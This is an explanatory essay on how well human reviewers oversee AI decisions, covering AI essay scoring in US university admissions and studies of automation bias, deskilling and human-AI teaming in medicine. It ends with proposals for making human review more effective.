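
People still make the admissions decisions, and a model helps determine the essay score, which is one of the facts they use. Espinoza has said that the most important factors are grades, the difficulty of an applicant's courses and the choice of subject, and that the essays add something for certain subjects. But the score can affect the result for a borderline applicant.

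Hiding the model's score from the first reader, as Texas did in its first trial of GRADE, would keep a busy reader from simply picking a score within two points of it.

The university argues that the model is consistent and fast. "The AI does not get tired," Espinoza told Gecker, and it can score about 250,000 essays in under an hour. Virginia Tech also says it can notify applicants earlier without raising application fees.

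### The first cycle

Virginia Tech expected to announce early decisions in late January 2026, a month sooner than usual. About half of that gain came from moving the early deadline from 15 November to 1 November. Applicants would still wait about two weeks less between the deadline and the decision.

The earlier schedule may not have lasted. Virginia Tech's *Dates & Deadlines for 2026-2027*, current as of July 2026, moves the early deadline two weeks later, to 15 November, and the decisions to late February, which is also when Virginia Tech (2025) promised them in the last year with two human readers. The timetable doesn't explain the change or mention AI. The university may have decided that applicants needed the extra two weeks, or the reading may have taken longer than it had hoped.

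Evidence on quality is harder to find. *Admissions in the Age of AI* (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026) presented the "human+machine" model to other admissions officers in April. *Behind the Algorithm* (Pacheco, 2026), a September session, was advertised as covering "outcomes observed" at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech. Neither session's description gives any results. The most useful figure would be how often another person read an answer and agreed with the model over the first reader, because a high rate would mean the model was catching real mistakes.

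### How UNC's scoring became public

UNC's system, Project Essay Grade from Measurement Incorporated, scores essays from one to four for writing quality, including grammar, vocabulary, sentence structure and length. The company trained it on scores from the admissions office's strongest readers, after a first pilot in 2018. UNC approved the current version in 2019.

Applicants had little chance of finding out how their essays were scored. Federal law gives enrolled students, but not rejected applicants, the right to see their admissions files. Aidan Hunt looked at his in 2020 and learned from a staff member that a computer had scored his essays. The student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, later obtained the office's instructions to readers and reported on them in *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (January 2025). At first the university said only that it used, or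 planned to use, AI for a basic evaluation of grammar and writing.

The newspaper then obtained the contract. The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) confirmed that the university had used the system for five admissions cycles, and reported a maximum budget of $53,000 for the latest. Applicants, parents and students complained afterward. The Daily Tar Heel (2025) argued in an editorial that applicants deserve to have only humans consider them. UNC then updated its admissions website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts.

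UNC gave two explanations of the score's purpose. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, said it let readers focus on an essay's content instead of its grammar. In The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), the university's media office said it helped readers validate their own scoring. But a reader who has stopped assessing grammar has no score of their own to validate, and is unlikely to notice when the software makes a mistake.

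Readers can override the score, and Feldman doubted that it would ever decide an application on its own. But slides from January 2023 instructed readers to pay attention to the automated essay scores, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when they reversed decisions because the office had to reduce its offers. This meant moving 700 North Carolina residents from the admit pool to the waiting list or rejection, and another 450 from the waiting list to rejection. The scores may have changed the outcome for some of those 1,150 people.

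The score is probably less informative now than in 2019, because any applicant can ask a chatbot to correct their grammar. An applicant whose essay has clumsy sentences may only have followed the rules against using a chatbot.

### Universities that kept human readers

The University of Southern California describes its application review as "entirely human". According to the university's *Humanizing the Admission Process*, its staff don't use AI even to calculate grade averages or summarise parts of an application. They read everything themselves because they want to understand each applicant's whole story.

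This promise is clearer than Virginia Tech's, and an applicant can understand it without knowing how scores combine, but it doesn't guarantee a careful reading. Ava Butzu, who used to read applications at the University of Michigan, was proud that the office chose not to use AI, but she remembered three months of full-time reading as drudgery. Michigan reduces the risk of careless reading by having staff review each application at least twice, according to *U-M Affirms Commitment to Transparency and Integrity in Admissions Process*. Virginia Tech found it could no longer do that at the speed applicants wanted.

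USC also rules out some uses that seem harmless. Summarizing essays is riskier than adding up grades, because a person can easily check a program's arithmetic. Stony Brook University in New York has tested AI that picks out facts such as a parent's death from essays and recommendation letters. This could help a hurried reader, but someone who relies on a summary that omits the death won't know to look for it.

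The University of Washington's graduate school bars AI from judging an applicant's potential, fit or likelihood of success, according to its *UWGS 2026 AI in Admissions Guidance* (2026). The school also tells departments to record which parts of their review only people carry out, such as scoring against a set of criteria. A department that followed this guidance probably could not use an AI model as a second reader, as Virginia Tech does.

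### Selection for medical training

The University of Michigan's medical school is developing a system that filters applications by grades and test scores, then uses AI to group applicants by what they wrote in their essays. The university's *Scaling Medical School Admissions Review with AI* explains that reviewers could then concentrate on promising and borderline applicants and spend less time on clear cases. The university's undergraduate admissions office does not use AI.

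The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, has published principles for using AI to select applicants. It advises institutions to keep human judgement in their decisions, tell applicants how they use AI and guard against bias. Schools and hospitals don't have to follow this advice.

In 2025, the screening tool Cortex displayed incorrect grades for some applicants to residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. A doctor choosing whom to interview could reason well and still make the wrong choice because of an incorrect grade. Keeping the decision with a person doesn't prevent this unless that person also checks the original transcript. Programmes could require that check before rejecting anyone because of a grade. Applicants could catch more of these errors if they could see what the tool displays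 about them.

### Who could overrule a university

Each of these institutions set its own limits on the use of AI. Virginia Tech announced its AI reader before applications opened, although the page with the essay questions doesn't mention it. UNC explained its system only after journalists found it. In autumn 2025, the National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section on AI to its ethics guide, urging colleges to be transparent and fair, but the guide doesn't give applicants anyone to appeal to.

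American law gives universities a lot of discretion over application essays. UNC's media office pointed out that no law requires the university to read essays or even ask for them. Courts can hear discrimination claims, and a state legislature could restrict the use of AI in public universities' admissions, but an applicant who suspects that a model misjudged an essay would struggle to prove it. Virginia Tech's own researchers validated its model, and its technology division audited the system's security. The university could let outside researchers test the model on past essays without giving up control of admissions.

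## Whether required human review catches machine errors

Rules that require a person to approve a machine's decision rely on that person to notice when the machine is wrong. Cigna's doctors could not have noticed, because they signed refusals without opening the files. Researchers have tested clinicians who do look at every case, often by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

### Mammogram readers shown wrong advice

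In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, the readers examined the same cases with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the program missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer pauses on these images with the program, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47, which suggests that the readers searched less when the program had marked nothing.

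The readers coped better with false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advised software makers to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false mark. They also warned against adding marks, because cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Makers will struggle to follow both pieces of advice, since a program that misses fewer cancers usually marks more healthy tissue.

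The study was small, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience working with AI. They also recommended fewer recalls in the second round for both kinds of case, so part of the change may be a general shift in their judgement rather than a response to the software.

In Milan, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the software's recommendations by one step on the scale for grading suspicion of cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the recommendation in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw it first. The figure was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced. The software's errors were far more common than they would be in a clinic, and half the mammograms showed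 cancer, so the study can't establish how often radiologists follow wrong recommendations in practice.

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation, and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to attend to, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

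Radiologists are sometimes more likely to correct a machine's error than a colleague's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists the marks that a first reader, either a radiologist or a program, had made on mammograms from 220 women. One of the researchers was affiliated with the program's maker. The odds that the second reader would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if it came from the program. Readers who knew whether the first reader was a person or a program corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% for those who did not.

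Most of the program's errors that the reviewers corrected were false alarms. Counting errors by both kinds of first reader, the reviewers dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. Both this study and the British one suggest that reviewers are better at rejecting a false mark than at finding an unmarked cancer. This weakness matters most for cancers in images the software classifies as normal.

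Human review may also work better when the errors are real and rare. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its mistake in only 12 of those. The count of 12 seems to leave out cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, in which review also failed.

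### Doctors using language models

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis along with a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

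Doctors whose AI advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, and doctors with correct advice scored 84.9%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the loss on them was about twice the average difference. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reported that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. Participants had more than 12 minutes for each case, so haste probably wasn't the main problem. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show that bad advice was worse than none. Some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the doctors who received it.

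Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record doctors' initial answers. Forty-six doctors in dermatology answered questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these, which is about the 50 to 65% catch rate one might hope for from an attentive reviewer.

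Citations are meant to help a reviewer check the machine. They helped doctors adopt correct advice, but they also made doctors much more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that a source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it.

Review worked better in a cardiology trial. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant invented details, many of them mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Cardiologists spotted most of the invented details, and the assessments they made with the model contained fewer errors overall. An invented detail is fairly easy to catch because the doctor can compare it with the file, but a wrong judgement about correct facts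 is harder to spot.

### Human and machine together, and each alone

A person who reviews a machine's output may still make worse decisions than the machine would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. A difference of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

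*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when the human was stronger than the AI, the two together beat the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. A person who outperforms the AI can tell when to ignore it, while a weaker one will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. They again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53, and that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain. The experiments also varied widely, from decisions to writing tasks,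 and no average will predict how well a particular clinic's reviewers will do.

Trials with doctors mostly follow this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In one from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care and a 2026 trial on diagnosis, doctors did better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an exception, a trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either the model alone or students without it.

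This evidence raises a problem for rules that give a person the final say on every case. As software overtakes clinicians at a task, such a rule becomes more likely to lower accuracy, even though it may have raised accuracy when it was written. People may still have something to add. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

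### Why review weakens as machines improve

If software makes 20,000 decisions a year and gets one in every 200 wrong, it makes 100 errors. A person who reviews every decision and catches half of the errors misses 50 a year and reads 400 cases for each error caught. At two minutes a case, that is more than 13 hours of reading per error caught.

| Machine's error rate | Errors | Caught | Left | Cases read per error caught |
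|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 40 |
| 1 in 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4,000 |

Thirteen hours may be reasonable for finding a cancer but not for correcting a trivial mistake in a form. The table also leaves out the reviewer's own errors. If the machine errs once in 200 decisions, a reviewer who wrongly overturns one correct decision in 400 would add about 50 errors and cancel out the whole benefit of review. If the machine errs once in 2,000, wrongly overturning one correct decision in 4,000 would be enough, and few people err that rarely over thousands of routine cases.

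The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer keeps catching half the errors as they become rarer. Someone who has approved 399 correct decisions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and will probably look at it less carefully.

### Loss of skill among colonoscopists

A reviewer can also get worse at the task itself. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, by pointing them out on screen during a colonoscopy. The centres then used it on some days and switched it off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors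 found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. This is more plausible than the 19 doctors forgetting within three months what an adenoma looks like, because each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

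But the study was observational, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at about the same time, in January 2022. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The patients also differed slightly, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall.

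Examinations with the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. Doctors might have lost some skill that the software only partly replaced, or the heavier workload and different patients might have lowered detection in every examination. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* found a "reassuring signal" in another study's results on AI-assisted colonoscopy.

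A randomised trial would be needed to settle whether the fall in Poland was a real loss of skill. If it was, having doctors work without the software on some days looks doubtful as a remedy, because the doctors in Poland already did this and the loss still occurred.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can therefore do harm.

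Imagine a benefits office whose software wrongly refuses one applicant in ten. Few people would accept the software deciding alone, so the office assigns a caseworker to approve each refusal, announces that a human makes every decision, and gets permission to go ahead. The caseworker has about eight minutes for each of the day's 60 refusals and catches some of the mistakes. When a family wrongly loses its income, investigators ask why the caseworker signed. The office and the software vendor can both point to the signature, although the caseworker had no say in how the software worked or how many cases arrived each day.

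When human reviewers miss a flawed system's errors, their oversight makes the system look acceptable and shifts blame for the errors to the person with the least control over it. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency used the algorithm.

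His argument applies best to systems that nobody would allow to run without a reviewer. It has less force against IDx-DR, which had to pass a trial on its own. It also doesn't show that review always fails, since the cardiologists caught most of the invented details. But he is right that those who rely on human review should have to show that it works, and Utah's figures on how often doctors agreed with its prescription software don't show that.

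### Making review more effective

Twenty hours of training, the usual answer, did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Practice with feedback looks more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 had told participants the right answer after each case. When people received the AI's explanations without that feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of human and AI alone. When they received both explanations and feedback, they tended to do 0.30 standard deviations better, although that gain could be due to chance.

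No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences might explain the result. Feedback is hard to provide in many of the jobs where review matters most. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for two years, and a doctor who approves a repeat prescription may never hear what happened. Clinics could instead give feedback on old cases with known outcomes. Before the London test of Google's software as a second reader, Warren and colleagues had readers practise on 100 cases that showed both the software's answer and the correct one. Those readers still overruled many of the software's correct recalls.

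More time only partly helps reviewers catch machine errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In about 7% of 560 AI-assisted assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, although the resulting errors were larger under pressure. A few seconds per case is still too little for a proper review, but extra time alone won't make reviewers doubt a plausible answer.

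There is only weak evidence that reviewers do better by forming their own opinion before they see the machine's, although many people recommend it. When the Milan radiologists read each mammogram before seeing the advice, they still changed a correct reading to match wrong advice in 33.9% of altered cases, only slightly below the 36.1% rate of following wrong advice that came first. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which a specially adapted chatbot gave doctors either a first or a second opinion. Diagnosis improved either way, slightly more when the AI's opinion came first, though that difference could have been due to chance.

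An independent first opinion is more useful if the person can't revise it to match the machine's. A separate rule can then combine the two opinions, as in double reading. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models outperformed either people or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. Combining independent opinions keeps the benefit of human judgement without asking anyone to spot errors in a machine's answer, but it takes as much human work as a full second reading.

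Heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the software roughly halved the error rates in Milan, to 17.8% when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. The researchers had changed the advice but probably not the heatmap, so a mismatch between them might have revealed the error, whereas a real mistake would affect both. The radiologists also always did the heatmap readings last, when they had had more practice.

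Reviewers could also concentrate on doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Some doctors also saw a note of the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is encouraging, but people had inserted the errors, so there was no reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. The models may well share mistakes that a chatbot makes on its own, and the light would then be green for wrong advice.

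Escalation sends people only the uncertain cases. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 20,000 decisions, and the least certain tenth of those decisions contains 80 of the errors. A reviewer who catches half the errors they see would read 2,000 cases and catch 40. Reviewing every case at the same rate would catch 50 but take ten times as long. If the reviewer were more alert because errors were more common, and caught 63% of them, escalation would catch as many as full review. The other 20 errors are in cases the software rated as more certain and would not be reviewed, so an institution would still need to check a sample of the cases it does not escalate.

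A hospital could also slip known errors into the reviewer's queue and remove them before they took effect. Experiments have used planted errors to measure automation bias, but none of those described here tested whether planting them regularly keeps reviewers alert. Planted errors would still help a hospital measure how many errors a reviewer catches. If one case in 200 contains a real error, a reviewer who handles 2,000 cases a year would see only about ten, which is too few to tell whether that person catches 30% or 70%. With 100 planted errors, the hospital could estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. It should also check the software. Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted by Hall, recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a set of cases representative of its own patients, since an update can change how well it performs.

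### Review as a hearing

People may want a human involved even if that makes the result less accurate. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of about 1,500 people at a breast clinic, 66.1% preferred a radiologist to report their mammogram even if AI were more accurate. The question was hypothetical, and answers may change once people have used AI reporting, but accuracy was not the only thing these patients cared about.

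Human review can also give a hearing to someone refused a benefit or a university place. Green discusses dignity, due process and individual justice as reasons to involve a person. A hearing requires a reviewer who listens to the applicant, has the authority to change the decision and explains the outcome. The reviewer does not need to be good at spotting the software's errors unaided, because the applicant can point them out.

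Not every case needs a hearing. If 1% of the people affected by 20,000 decisions asked for an hour each, the hearings would take 200 hours, compared with 667 for a two-minute check of every file. The institution could offer them even if the software were more accurate than the people conducting them. Applicants who still lost would at least have had an answer from someone who had considered their case.

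But people can ask for a hearing only if they know something may have gone wrong. A student can dispute a grade, while a woman whose mammogram the software wrongly cleared has no reason to complain until she has symptoms.
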